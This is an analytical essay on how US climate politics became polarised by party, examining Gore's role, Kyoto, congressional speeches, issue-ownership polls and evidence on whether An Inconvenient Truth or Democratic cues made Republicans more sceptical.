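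Karol's account counts against the claim that conservatives turned away because the left owned the issue. If he is right, each party's position followed from alliances it had made before modern environmentalism existed, so Republican politicians did not need to react to the Democrats at all. He claims only that these alliances made the environment likely to become a partisan issue, with the Democrats on the green side. They do not predict the exact positions the parties would take or how far apart they would end up.

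AI Impacts, a research group that mostly studies artificial intelligence, makes nearly the opposite case in *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*. It argues that Republicans became anti-environmentalist only after 1990, because of particular people's choices about whom to ally with. Its best evidence is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Reagan called the treaty "a monumental achievement", and the Senate approved it unanimously. AI Impacts also notes that the partisan gap among ordinary voters shrank during the 1980s as concern rose in both parties.

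Politicians began to divide by party over the environment in general before 1990. Karol found that party had been growing steadily more important to members' scores since the late 1970s. The year 1990 is more plausible as the start of the divide over climate, which few politicians had discussed before the 1980s.

### Gore's hearings and the summer of 1988

Al Gore, a Democrat from Tennessee, entered the House of Representatives in 1977. As a student he had taken classes with Roger Revelle, one of the first scientists to study global warming. When the Reagan administration moved to cut climate research, Gore led hearings against the cuts, and the administration partly reversed them. He kept holding hearings on climate change after he moved to the Senate in 1985.

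At this point voters didn't associate climate change with either party, because hardly any of them knew of it. The few politicians who took an interest came from both parties. John Chafee, a Republican senator from Rhode Island, chaired his own hearings on the greenhouse effect in 1986. Parties usually become associated with an issue by giving it attention, and Gore had started early, but only other politicians and some scientists were in a position to notice.

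The public began to notice climate change in 1988. That summer there was a severe drought, fires burned in Yellowstone National Park, and the Mississippi ran so low that barges struggled to use it. In June the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain that global warming was under way. Many climate scientists thought he had claimed more than the evidence supported, and a few publicly rebuked him.

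Environmental groups had shown only occasional interest in global warming before then, but they now made it a main cause, partly because it connected things they already wanted. As AI Impacts recounts, groups that cared about tropical forests, energy conservation or air pollution could all present their own remedy as a way to cut carbon dioxide. Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator from Colorado, said openly that supporters of energy conservation should "try to ride the global warming issue". He reasoned that saving energy was good policy even if the theory turned out to be wrong. That argument is reasonable to someone who already favours energy conservation, but a conservative who disliked energy regulation could hear it as an admission that the policy had come before the science.

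The environmental organisations that took up climate had already started to endorse Democrats for president. In Germany, climate also went to the party already associated with the environment, but in the United States the environmental movement took up the issue first and the Democratic Party acquired it through the movement.

Neither party can have had a secure hold on climate in 1988, because the Republican candidate for president still thought he could win votes by promising more on it than the Democrat. On 31 August, less than a month before Margaret Thatcher's speech to the Royal Society, George H. W. Bush told an audience in Michigan that people who felt powerless against the greenhouse effect were forgetting "the White House effect". He promised to call an international conference on the environment, and the next day he attacked his Democratic opponent, Michael Dukakis, over pollution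 in Boston Harbor.

Bush's record in office was mixed. In May 1989 Hansen told a hearing chaired by Gore that the White House budget office had altered his written testimony to make his conclusions sound less certain, and the dispute embarrassed the administration. Bush signed a major strengthening of the Clean Air Act in 1990 and the UN climate convention in 1992, after his negotiators had kept binding limits on emissions out of the convention. The Senate approved the convention so easily that nobody asked for a recorded vote. Democrats were coming to demand more action than Republicans offered, but both parties still accepted in public that there was a problem, which is close to what Egan calls a consensus issue.

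### The 1992 campaign

Gore published *Earth in the Balance* in January 1992, and it became a bestseller. The book was ambitious for a politician with presidential hopes. He wanted to make rescuing the environment the central organising principle of civilisation, and proposed that the world give up the internal combustion engine within about 25 years. Six months later Bill Clinton, the Democratic candidate, chose Gore as his running mate.

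Republicans used Gore's book against him. In the vice-presidential debate, Dan Quayle said that under its proposals American taxpayers would spend $100 billion a year on environmental projects abroad. Gore denied this. In the last week of the campaign, Bush called Gore "Ozone Man" and warned that under the Democrats "we'll be up to our neck in owls" and every American would be out of work. He was referring to the northern spotted owl, whose protection had restricted logging in the Pacific north-west.

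This was a sitting president casting the issue as left-wing. Bush wanted people to think that only an extremist would care about such things as much as Gore did. He did not dispute the science, though, and warned instead of a threat to jobs. His nickname for Gore referred to a problem on which Reagan had signed a treaty while Bush was vice-president. The economy dominated the election, so the attack may have reached few voters who were not already receptive to it.

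By the end of 1992, climate had become a Democratic issue among politicians, in the sense that the party had put Al Gore, the best-known climate advocate, on its national ticket. There is little evidence that the public also associated climate with the Democrats. When polls from the time asked about party at all, they mostly asked about the environment as a whole.

### The energy tax and Kyoto

The new administration soon proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs), a unit of heat. It proposed the tax mainly to reduce the budget deficit, and the tax applied to energy rather than carbon dioxide, though people sometimes remember it as an attempt at a carbon tax. It exempted solar, wind and geothermal power but covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which also emit almost no carbon dioxide.

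The tax was very unpopular. The administration offered exemptions to particular industries to win support, which reduced what the tax would achieve and encouraged other industries to ask for exemptions. The House passed it in May 1993 by 219 votes to 213 as part of a budget that no Republican supported. It did not pass the Senate, where Democrats had a majority but David Boren, a Democrat from oil-producing Oklahoma, would not vote for it. Congress settled for a small increase in the petrol tax.

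In the 1994 elections Republicans won the House for the first time in forty years. AI Impacts says that opposition to the energy tax helped them, and that members who had voted for the tax suffered in the election. It also cites the National Rifle Association's campaign against a ban on assault weapons and the Republicans' decision to run a national campaign. With so many causes, it is hard to say how much the tax mattered. Republicans could at least conclude that opposing an energy tax was safe, but they could have learned that from any unpopular tax, whichever party was associated with climate change.

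Democrats had an unpopular energy policy by then, but the party was still too divided to have a clear reputation on climate itself. Its members from coal, oil and car-making districts were among the main obstacles to any limit on emissions.

In July 1997, as governments prepared to negotiate binding limits on emissions in Kyoto, Japan, the Senate passed a resolution on the treaty by 95 votes to 0. Its sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution said that the United States should not sign a treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also committing developing countries to limit theirs in the same period, or one that would seriously harm the American economy.

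That vote is good evidence that the parties had not yet split over the treaty, but weaker evidence that they agreed about climate change. Some senators who wanted a treaty, including the Democrat John Kerry, voted yes because they took the resolution as advice to the negotiators. Others presumably voted yes because they wanted no treaty at all.

Gore flew to Kyoto in December to rescue the talks, which produced a protocol with no emissions limits for developing countries. The administration signed it the following year but never sent it to the Senate, where it would have needed a two-thirds vote. AI Impacts is unsure whether to blame the Senate for constraining the negotiators or the administration for ignoring clear advice. Either way, the country's best-known climate policy now belonged to a Democratic administration, with Gore as its public face.

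Voters began to divide at about this time. In 1997 Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to tell Gallup that global warming had already begun. The administration ran a publicity campaign for the treaty, and conservative think tanks answered with their own. Polls before and after the debate showed that overall opinion hardly moved, but strong Democrats moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans moved away from it. This is the earliest sign that ordinary Americans were sorting themselves by party on climate, about sixteen years after Gore's first hearings. The polls cannot show whether Republicans were reacting to Clinton and Gore or listening to their own side, because Republicans heard from both at once.

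### Who spoke about climate in Congress

Guber, Bohr and Dunlap (2020), in *'Time to Wake Up'*, offer a more systematic record of the years after that. They collected every House and Senate floor speech between 1996 and 2015 that contained the words "climate change", "global warming" or "greenhouse gas". Many of the 5,707 speeches mentioned the subject only in passing, so they kept the 2,727 that used those terms at least twice.

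Senators gave far more than their share of the speeches on climate, given that the Senate has 100 members and the House has 435. Speeches peaked between 2007 and 2009, around the release of Gore's film and the debates on cap-and-trade, under which government limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit. The busiest week was in June 2008, when the Senate debated a cap-and-trade bill sponsored by Joe Lieberman, an independent, and John Warner, a Republican.

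Most Democrats kept quiet during that debate, even though climate was seen as their party's issue. Petrol cost nearly $4 a gallon, and they did not want to defend a bill that would raise energy prices. Republicans did much of the talking and focused on costs. A similar bill passed the House in 2009 but never reached a final vote in the Senate, and Democrats then said even less about climate for a few years.

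Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat from Rhode Island, did a great deal to end the silence. In April 2012 he began giving a speech on climate every week the Senate met, usually to a nearly empty chamber. He gave 139 of the speeches in the collection, more than anyone else. Guber and colleagues calculate that these made up 12% of all climate speeches by Senate Democrats since he took office in 2007, and 32% of those since his weekly series began. The 12% figure implies that Senate Democrats gave around 1,150 climate speeches between 2007 and 2015, more than two-fifths of all those in the collection, which covers both parties and both chambers over twenty years. Measured by attention, Democrats clearly owned climate in the Senate by then, though much of their lead came from Whitehouse.

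To study what members said, the researchers used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same speeches, without a preset list of topics. They settled on 18 groups, read the 50 most typical speeches in each to name it, and compared how much each party used them.

- Democrats spoke more about extreme weather, public health and the jobs that clean energy might create.
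- Republicans spoke more about cap-and-trade, international agreements, energy production and doubts about the science.
- Both parties spoke about melting ice and rising seas. The Republicans who did so most were Wayne Gilchrest and Roscoe Bartlett, both from Maryland, which has a low coastline.

In 1996, the two parties' use of the topics that the researchers tracked over time did not differ by more than the margin of error. The parties then diverged on nearly every topic. This timing fits the Senate's unanimous vote in 1997 and the lack of a gap between the parties in Gallup's poll.

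Republicans also changed how they expressed doubt. They continued to attack the science directly, as when Jim Inhofe of Oklahoma said in 2007 that the case for alarm was "falling apart", but after 2009 they expressed more of their doubt through stories and jokes. John Carter of Texas described a round of golf in the 1960s during which the temperature fell from 90 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit, and asked whether that had been George W. Bush's fault. Ted Poe, also of Texas, told the House that "the groundhog is a better predictor of the weather than Al Gore". Guber and colleagues think this style persuades people more easily than Democrats' lists of evidence and is harder to rebut, but they base that on other research and did not test it.

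The study is an imperfect measure of which party owns the issue. Members of Congress speak more when their party is in the minority, so some of the rise and fall reflects which party controlled each chamber. The model also counts words without identifying the speaker's beliefs, so a Democrat who quotes a sceptic to refute him adds to the "denial" topic. Almost nobody watches these speeches, so they reach voters mainly when journalists report them.

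### What the ownership polls show

By the mid-2000s, Democrats had a large lead with the public, at least on the environment. In a *Los Angeles Times*/Bloomberg poll begun in late July 2006, 50% said Democrats in Congress did a better job on environmental issues and 22% said Republicans did, according to The Democratic Strategist, a blog sympathetic to the party. Fox News (2026) has asked registered voters about climate itself since 2017, and YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* (2025) asked adult citizens about the environment.

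| Date | Poll | Issue | Democrats | Republicans | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2006 | *Los Angeles Times*/Bloomberg | Environment | 50% | 22% | 28 |
| June 2017 | Fox News | Climate change | 63% | 26% | 37 |
| June 2018 | Fox News | Climate change | 55% | 22% | 33 |
| October 2022 | Fox News | Climate change | 56% | 36% | 20 |
| July 2025 | Fox News | Climate change | 59% | 36% | 23 |
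| December 2025 | YouGov | Environment | 41% | 23% | 18 |
| April 2026 | Fox News | Climate change | 64% | 35% | 29 |

The Democrats' 29-point lead on climate change in the April 2026 poll was their largest on any of the twelve issues it covered. *Climate change opinion and recent presidential elections*, by Burgess, Suarez and Dancer, cites another survey in which the lead was 26 points, also among the largest that either party had on any issue.

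The Democratic lead on climate has not grown over time, and was a little larger in 2017 than it is now. Yet Republicans and Democrats have moved much further apart in their beliefs about climate since 2006. If rejection among conservatives simply followed the strength of Democratic ownership, the two should have risen together. Ownership might still have started that rejection, and other things might have sustained it.

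The lead seems to depend on who is in power. It averaged 19 points across the seven Fox polls taken while Joe Biden was president and about 30 across the four taken under Donald Trump. It was smallest, at 12 points, in August 2022, the week Senate Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history. That single result could be a fluke, but the overall pattern agrees with Stiers and Dassonneville's results for governing parties in other countries.

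Some of these comparisons are risky because the polls' methods differ. Fox's interviewers press people who call the parties equal to pick one. Almost everyone now does, but in June 2018, 15% still said "equal." YouGov offers "both about the same" and "not sure" as answers, and 36% chose one of those. That alone could explain why the Democratic lead is smaller in YouGov's poll.

All of these questions measure competence ownership, and respondents usually favor their own party when answering them. In YouGov's poll, 86% of Democrats said their own party was better on the environment. Among Republicans, 53% named their own party and 9% named the Democrats, while the rest saw no difference or were not sure. More Republicans named their own party on health care (66%) and tariffs (75%), so the environment is a relatively weak issue for the party even among its supporters.

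None of these pollsters asked the Belgian question about which party comes to mind first. Across the American electorate as a whole, the party people consider most competent on climate may also be the one they associate with it, but the two are likely to differ most among committed Republicans, the people the theory is about.

Being identified with the climate issue may have won Democrats some votes. Burgess and colleagues estimate that the issue shifted the 2020 presidential vote 3 to 4 points away from Republicans. About two-thirds of voters called climate change somewhat or very important, and 77% of those voters chose Biden. Many of them would have voted for a Democrat anyway, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers separated the effect of climate from related influences on the vote.

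In April 2026, however, only 1% of Americans named climate or the environment as the most important issue facing the country. The Democrats' advantage also shrinks when pollsters ask about energy, which includes much of climate policy. In July 2025 Fox News found Democrats ahead by 23 points on climate change but by only 6 on energy policy. A few weeks earlier, Morning Consult's *What Drives Voter Trust on Energy Issues* (2025) found voters about evenly split on which party in Congress to trust with energy. Concern about climate helped the Democrats on that question, while Republicans benefited from the belief that they would make the country energy independent.

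## Did Al Gore and his film turn Republicans against climate science?

*An Inconvenient Truth* is a documentary about a slide presentation on global warming that Al Gore had given for years. It opened in May 2006, won two Academy Awards and helped Gore win a share of the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize. People who say that Democrats turned conservatives against climate science often have this episode in mind.

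Few Americans saw the film in a cinema. Monthly figures in *The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) add up to about $22.5 million in American ticket sales between June and September 2006. At the prices of the time, that is around three and a half million tickets, or one for every 65 adults. More people saw it later on DVD. Anthony Leiserowitz, a Yale researcher who studied the audience, said viewers tended to be liberal, Democratic, well educated and female.

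The film contains little party politics. In *Al Gore's movie*, the climate scientist Eric Steig (2006), who had seen a preview in Seattle, called the film "decidedly non-partisan in its outlook", apart from a few subtle references to the Bush administration. Gore spends most of it on the evidence for warming and the likely consequences. His only specific requests, such as changing a light bulb, driving less and planting a tree, appear during the closing credits.

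Gore was about as partisan a presenter as the film could have had. He had lost the 2000 presidential election to George W. Bush after weeks of legal fights over the count. In that year's exit polls, 86% of Democrats said they had voted for him, compared with 8% of Republicans. Conservatives had been attacking him over the environment since the 1992 campaign, and Dunlap dates conservative commentators' attacks on climate science itself to the 1990s.

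### Gore in the news

Most people knew the film mainly from news coverage. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula counted how often Gore appeared in stories about climate change and published the results in The Conversation in 2017.

| Climate stories featuring Gore | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 48% | 57% |
| Network television news | 16% | 23% |
| Largest newspapers | 13% | 17% |

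Fox News, which has a mostly conservative audience, referred explicitly to Gore's film in 28% of its climate stories in 2006. Jim Inhofe, the Republican senator best known for denying climate change, appeared in none of those stories and in only 1% of the network's climate stories in 2007.

Merkley and Stecula think this coverage helped turn Republicans away. Democratic politicians appeared in climate news more often than Republican ones and consistently argued for action. Until Barack Obama became president, Republican politicians gave mixed messages, and only a small fraction of those messages explicitly denied the science. Republican viewers looking for guidance would have found a clear cue from Democrats but not much of one from their own party. Merkley and Stecula later tested the role of Democratic cues more generally in *Party Cues in the News* (2020).

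The counts would look the same if Fox viewers were following trusted presenters and guests who mocked Gore, rather than reacting to Gore himself. Fox's editors chose to feature him so often, and a count of politicians doesn't include what presenters and guests said about him. The counts are also shares of stories, so they don't show how much climate news Fox viewers saw.

### The 2014 dispute

The argument over Gore's responsibility intensified in April 2014, around the launch of *Years of Living Dangerously*, a television series about climate change with Hollywood presenters. In a *New York Times* article titled "Global Warming Scare Tactics", Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group, argued that frightening people about climate disasters "inspire[s] denial, fatalism and polarization". They cited Gore's film as one example.

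Joe Romm, a climate blogger who also advised the television series, replied that the polls did not support them. In *"Exciting" Public Opinion Study Debunks Claim Al Gore Polarized the Climate Debate* (Romm, 2012), he had already argued that the divide widened sharply in 2009, long after the film, and that Gore's efforts had if anything narrowed it for a while. Two sociologists, Robert Brulle and Aaron McCright, agreed with Romm, saying that no reputable researcher would claim that Gore had contributed to partisanship on climate.

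That claim was too strong. A year earlier, the political scientist Deborah Guber had written in *A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013) that it was "tempting to suggest" that activists such as Gore had emboldened the opposition and helped to politicise the issue. That same week, Leiserowitz told an interviewer that the film had engaged some people, but that at least as many "were turned off because they disliked Al Gore" already.

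Nordhaus and Shellenberger used that interview in their reply, the Breakthrough Institute's *How "An Inconvenient Truth" Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate*. Their main evidence was Gallup polling in which the partisan gap in the share who worried "a great deal" or "a fair amount" about global warming rose from 24 points in 2006 to 35 in 2008. They also pointed out that Romm's chart compared liberals with conservatives, whose views had diverged earlier, instead of Democrats with Republicans.

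The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Brulle said his research should "close down forever" the idea that Gore had caused the polarisation, which sounds like a denial that Gore started the divide. Nordhaus and Shellenberger had claimed only that he widened a divide that already existed. Leiserowitz's comments were mostly about Gore as a symbol of the divide, although he also thought that dislike of Gore had put people off the message.

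### The polls before and after

Gallup's environment poll is a good test of whether the film started or widened the divide, because Gallup conducts it every March and the 2006 poll came about two months before the film opened. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) reports the answers to six questions by party, and the table shows the partisan gap on each in percentage points.

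| Gallup question | 2001 | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of warming have already begun | 12 | 25 | 34 | 41 |
| Human activity is the main cause | 17 | 25 | 32 | 37 |
| News exaggerates the problem | 21 | 38 | 42 | 47 |
| Most scientists believe warming is occurring | 10 | 20 | 21 | 30 |
| Serious threat in own lifetime | 13 | 22 | 23 | 32 |
| Worry a great deal | 22 | 32 | 29 | 34 |
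| **Average gap** | 16 | 27 | 30 | 37 |
| **Average change per year since the previous column** | | 2.2 | 1.6 | 3.3 |

The film cannot have started the divide, because the average gap was already 27 points before it opened. Gore may have helped to start it as vice-president, when he was the public face of the Kyoto treaty, but showing that would require separate evidence.

The numbers also do not support the claim that the film widened the divide. The average gap grew by 2.2 points a year in the five years before the film and by 1.6 points a year in the two years after it. It then grew by 3.3 points a year between 2008 and 2010, when Obama took office and Congress fought over cap-and-trade. This fits Romm's view that the larger jump came later.

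Two of the questions fit the claim better. The gaps on whether warming has begun and on what causes it both grew faster after the film than before. By March 2008, each was about 4 points wider than it would have been at the earlier pace. Both questions are about basic facts, so a defender of the claim could reasonably say they matter most. But the gap on what scientists believe, which the film might also have affected, hardly changed.

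Nordhaus and Shellenberger's figure, an 11-point rise in the gap in two years, looks much larger than any change in the table. But the rise appears only if we count people who worry "a fair amount" along with those who worry "a great deal". If we count only those who worry "a great deal", the gap on the same question shrank from 32 points to 29.

If both sources sorted respondents by party in the same way, all of the widening in the partisan gap came from the share who said they worried a fair amount, in the middle of the scale. Republicans were 8 points more likely than Democrats to give that answer in 2006 and 6 points less likely in 2008. A backlash among mildly concerned Republicans could produce this change, but so could a rise in mild concern among Democrats, and the two can't be told apart from the published gaps alone.

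Sampling error is another reason for caution. Each poll interviewed about 1,000 adults, of whom roughly 300 would have belonged to each party. A change in the party gap from one such poll to another has a margin of error of around 10 points. The 11-point rise only just exceeds that margin, and none of the changes between 2006 and 2008 in the table exceed it.

The partisan gaps in Pew's polls, as the Breakthrough Institute reports them, also grew between 2006 and 2008, from 26 points to 31 on whether humans cause the warming and from 30 to 35 on whether it is a very serious problem. Each gap grew by 2.5 points a year, close to the pace in Gallup's polls before the film. Pew's 2006 figures may not predate the film, since the polls from that year that Jacobsen cites took place in June and July, when it was already in cinemas.

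### Republicans' own answers

Republicans' own answers are better evidence than the gap, which can grow just because Democrats become more worried. The same Gallup polls give these percentages for Republicans:

| Republicans who said | 2001 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of warming have already begun | 49% | 45% | 46% | 42% | 29% |
| Human activity is the main cause | 53% | 44% | 46% | 40% | 31% |
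| They worry a great deal | 23% | 19% | 24% | 21% | 11% |
| News exaggerates the problem | 41% | 52% | 56% | 59% | 72% |

By March 2007, the film had been out for nine months and had just won its Academy Awards. Republicans were no less likely than a year earlier to accept that warming had begun or that people were causing it, and slightly more of them worried about it a great deal. More also thought the news exaggerated the problem, which may have been a reaction to the amount of coverage. If Gore had provoked a quick backlash against the science, it should have been visible by then.

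Belief fell over the following year, and then fell much further. The share of Republicans who said that warming had begun dropped by 20 points between 2001 and 2010. It fell 4 points before the film, 3 in the two years after it, and 13 in the two years after that.

A delayed reaction is possible. Gore featured in even more of Fox's climate stories in 2007 than in 2006, and he won the Nobel Prize that October. But Brulle and Jenkins (2012), in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, say that Republican politicians began a "drum-beat" of criticism in 2007, after the film's success, questioning how serious climate change was. Voters may have been responding to those politicians, who may in turn have been responding to Gore. In that case, the film contributed indirectly.

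Comparing polls from before and after the film cannot show whether it turned Republicans against climate science, because other events could also have moved opinion. The Democrats won control of Congress in November 2006, the UN's climate panel published a major report in 2007, and a presidential campaign followed. The comparison also cannot show what would have happened without the film. The gap between the parties might have stopped growing in 2006, though nothing in the earlier figures suggests that it was about to.

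Other environmental problems are a rough control group, since Gore's film was not about them. Guber compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 that asked how much people worried about six problems, including global warming, toxic waste, air pollution and the loss of rainforests. In 1990, Democrats and Republicans had similar levels of worry. By 2010, Republicans worried less than Democrats about the other problems as well as global warming.

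Guber then combined the six answers into a scale from 0 to 18 and adjusted for age, education, income, race and gender. The predicted difference between a liberal Democrat and a conservative Republican was 1.0 point in 1990, 2.1 in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010. Because the scale covers other problems besides global warming, something broader than a film about climate was dividing the parties. The gap was widest on global warming, though, so causes specific to climate probably mattered too. Gore could be one of them, but polls taken ten years apart can't show whether the gap grew after his film came out in 2006.

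### What the film did to its viewers and to the public

Researchers who measured the film's effects more directly mostly found that it made people more concerned about climate change, but their methods could easily have missed a backlash.

*"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (Nolan, 2010) reports one study of cinema-goers and another of students. Watching the film increased their knowledge of the causes of global warming, their concern about it and their willingness to cut their own emissions. In the second study, that willingness did not necessarily lead to action a month later. People who buy a ticket to a film about climate are unlikely to be hostile to begin with, so the first study is weak evidence about Republicans who stayed away.

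Jacobsen tested whether the film changed people's behaviour by looking at purchases of carbon offsets, which fund projects such as renewable energy or tree planting to make up for the buyer's own emissions. Carbonfund, a non-profit seller, supplied records of 12,902 purchases between March 2006 and March 2008, and the film's distributor supplied a list of the 1,389 zip codes where the film had played. Jacobsen compared purchases within ten miles of a showing with those further away, before, during and after the film's run.

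In June and July 2006, offset purchases near the cinemas rose by about 50% relative to purchases elsewhere. The two groups followed similar trends in the months before the film and after it left cinemas, so the film probably caused the rise. The offsets usually lasted a year, but Jacobsen found no second rise when they came up for renewal. The effect was also small in absolute terms, at about 182 extra offsets from this seller, worth around $16,000.

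Jacobsen also found that the film played more in areas that had voted Democratic in 2004. Its estimated effect on offset sales was somewhat larger in conservative areas, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against a backlash, because offset sales can only reflect people whom the film persuaded. A Republican who couldn't stand Gore was probably not buying offsets before the film, so a backlash would not have lowered sales.

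The broadest study, *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012), combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of Americans' concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010. It compared this index with measures of the weather, scientific publications, media coverage, campaigning, politicians' statements and votes, and the economy. It measured attention to the film by counting mentions in the *New York Times*. Concern was significantly higher when the newspaper mentioned the film more often. Brulle and Jenkins describe the effect as strong but brief, lasting about a year.

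Brulle thinks the film worked mainly by generating news coverage. He told PBS that how many people saw it was not what mattered (quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle*, 2013). The size of the audience supports this view. Pew found that the share of Americans who blamed human activity for global warming rose from 41% to 50% between June and July 2006, and Jacobsen thinks the film plausibly caused some of that rise. Even if every ticket sold that summer had gone to a sceptic who came out convinced, the national figure would have risen by only about 1.5 points. The rest of the rise must have come from news coverage, other events or chance.

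### Higher concern and a wider gap

A film can widen the partisan gap in concern about global warming without turning anyone against the science, if it raises concern in both parties but more in one than the other. Between March 2006 and March 2007, the share of Democrats who worried a great deal about global warming rose from 51% to 58%, and the share of Republicans who did rose from 19% to 24%, so the gap grew from 32 points to 34.

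Average concern can also rise despite a backlash among Republicans. If a film raised concern by 10 points among Democrats and lowered it by 4 among Republicans, average concern in a country split evenly between the two would rise by 3 points, and the gap between the parties would widen by 14.

Brulle and colleagues' index combines both parties' answers, so it cannot distinguish between these cases. It is good evidence that attention to the film went with higher concern overall, but it cannot "close down forever" the idea that Gore polarised the public. In *Ten years on*, a favourable review of research on the film, Cook (2016) says the study also found that polarisation fell after the release. That claim seems to come from Romm's article, where Romm bases it on a separate chart of liberals and conservatives by McCright and Dunlap. In Gallup's figures by party, the gap on whether warming had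 begun narrowed only from 25 points to 24 in the first year, and the gaps on the other three questions asked in both years widened.

There is also disagreement about whether the film was advocacy or part of the partisan fight. Brulle and colleagues found that the partisan fight among politicians influenced public concern more than anything else they measured. Concern rose with statements by Democrats in Congress and fell with Republican votes against climate bills. But they counted mentions of the film as advocacy, separately from politicians' cues. Nordhaus and Shellenberger cited the finding as support for their own view, since a film presented by a former Democratic presidential candidate could easily count as part of the partisan fight.

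Romm called the film mostly a science documentary. Jon Krosnick, a Stanford researcher who studies public opinion on climate, replied that it depends on whether audiences respond to the content or to a politician delivering it, and that researchers could test this. Krosnick admired the study but had doubts about the index, because it mixes questions about personal risk with questions about the country. The study also left out cable news, including the channel where Gore was most prominent.

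### Gore as a symbol

There is better evidence that Gore became a symbol of the issue. Leiserowitz and his colleagues sort Americans into groups by their views on global warming, and call the most sceptical group the "Dismissive". Leiserowitz said that when many of these people think of global warming, they think of Gore, feel intense dislike and disregard his message. This is close to associative ownership, except that people think first of a politician instead of a party. Leiserowitz gave no figures, and people who already rejected the science may have been the most likely to think of Gore.

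His account may also explain why the polls showed so little change right after the film. People who already told Gallup that they did not worry about global warming at all could not give a lower answer, even if Gore annoyed them. The film could have made them harder to persuade later without changing Gallup's percentages.

Opponents of climate policy saw that Gore was useful to them. Myron Ebell, who ran the energy and environment programme at a free-market think tank, called him "a wonderful target for our side" in an interview reported in *How Al Gore Galvanized the Climate Change Movement* (Khan, 2012). Many sceptics were delighted by news that Gore's house in Tennessee used about 20 times as much electricity and gas as the national average, according to *Al Gore's Outsourcing Solution* (Easterbrook, 2007). The news was easy to understand and made the film's requests look hypocritical,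 though it had no bearing on whether the planet was warming.

By 2010, Republican politicians could use Gore's name as shorthand for climate change. Guber recounts that when snowstorms hit Washington that February, Inhofe encouraged his grandchildren to build an igloo on Capitol Hill and named it "Al Gore's new home". Another Republican senator, Jim DeMint, wrote that it would keep snowing "until Al Gore cries 'uncle'". These jokes work only on people who already connect Gore with climate change and enjoy seeing him embarrassed.

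Nearly all voters had an opinion of Gore, though few could assess a climate model. A symbol like him can make it easier to hold an opinion on climate change without knowing much about it. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes climate change as a formerly "hard" issue that seemed to require technical expertise, but has become "easy" for many people because their reactions to it are now familiar and symbolic.

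A less partisan presenter would have deprived the film's opponents of a convenient target, but they would still have objected to regulation and had the means to publicise their objections.

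## Did statements by Democrats make Republican voters more sceptical?

Gore was the best known of many Democrats who called for action on climate change. Republican voters heard from the others too, mostly through the news. Merkley and Stecula, who counted Gore's appearances in climate stories, argue that hearing these calls from the opposing party made Republican voters more sceptical.

In an essay quoted in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula call the rise in Republican denial partly a response to messages from the right, but also "a reaction against affirmative calls to action from prominent Democrats". Many activists and researchers blame a long campaign of misinformation by conservatives and industry, but Merkley and Stecula found relatively little evidence that this campaign reached or influenced the public directly.

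### How a rival's endorsement could repel voters

Few people can assess climate science for themselves, so they rely on shortcuts. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* describes voters who mechanically follow signals from their party and preferred media, with little regard for accuracy. Republicans can also use Democrats' statements as a shortcut, and this is one way those statements could make them more sceptical. Someone who has disagreed with Democrats about taxes, guns and welfare might reasonably expect to disagree with them about climate. If only Democrats are calling for action, that person might also guess that Republicans oppose it.

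The political scientist Adam Berinsky made a similar argument about the Iraq war in *In Time of War* (2009). At first, Democratic politicians did not clearly oppose the war, but Democratic voters turned against it anyway. Berinsky thought they were judging the war by President Bush's support for it. If he is right, voters can divide along party lines even when only one party has taken a clear position.

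Statements by Democrats could also make Republican voters more sceptical because those voters dislike Democrats. It is unpleasant to agree with people you can't stand, especially if others might then take you for one of them. Kennedy, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptualizing Affective Climate Polarization*, point out that researchers usually explain the climate divide by worldviews, elite cues and misinformation, although political divisions are also emotional. Research has found that partisans increasingly dislike one another, and the paper applies this finding to climate.

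These explanations lead to different predictions. If Republicans are drawing inferences from a Democrat's statement, it should most affect those who know little about the issue, and have no effect once they know where their own party stands. If dislike of Democrats is the cause, the statement should most affect committed partisans, however much they know, and should still make them somewhat more sceptical when Republicans have said the same thing.

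Republican voters usually heard from both parties at once, so any test also has to rule out that they were following their own party rather than reacting to Democrats.

### The campaign before Kyoto

On 6 October 1997, the Clinton White House held a televised conference on climate change to build support for the Kyoto treaty. *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming* (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, 2000) compares public opinion before and after the campaign, using a telephone survey of 688 adults that finished the day before the conference and another of 725 different adults that began in late December, after the Kyoto talks.

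The campaign attracted coverage. The researchers found 214 newspaper stories and 12 television stories about global warming between July and September, and 519 newspaper stories and 224 television stories between October and December. Most of the later stories contained at least one assertion that warming was real. Only 15% of the newspaper stories and 8% of the television stories contained an outright expression of doubt.

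The share of people who said they had thought about global warming a lot or a moderate amount rose from 54% to 65%. But the share who believed that the world had been warming rose only from 77% to 79%, and most other answers hardly changed. The researchers found larger changes when they looked separately at people who called themselves strong Democrats and strong Republicans.

| Share who said that | Strong Democrats, before and after | Strong Republicans, before and after | Partisan gap, before and after |
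|---|---|---|---|
| The world has probably been warming | 73%, 87% | 68%, 69% | 5, 18 |
| It will warm in the future | 75%, 77% | 66%, 55% | 9, 22 |
| Government should limit air pollution by business | 88%, 94% | 84%, 80% | 4, 14 |
| Countries that receive American aid should have to cut air pollution | 74%, 84% | 67%, 70% | 7, 14 |

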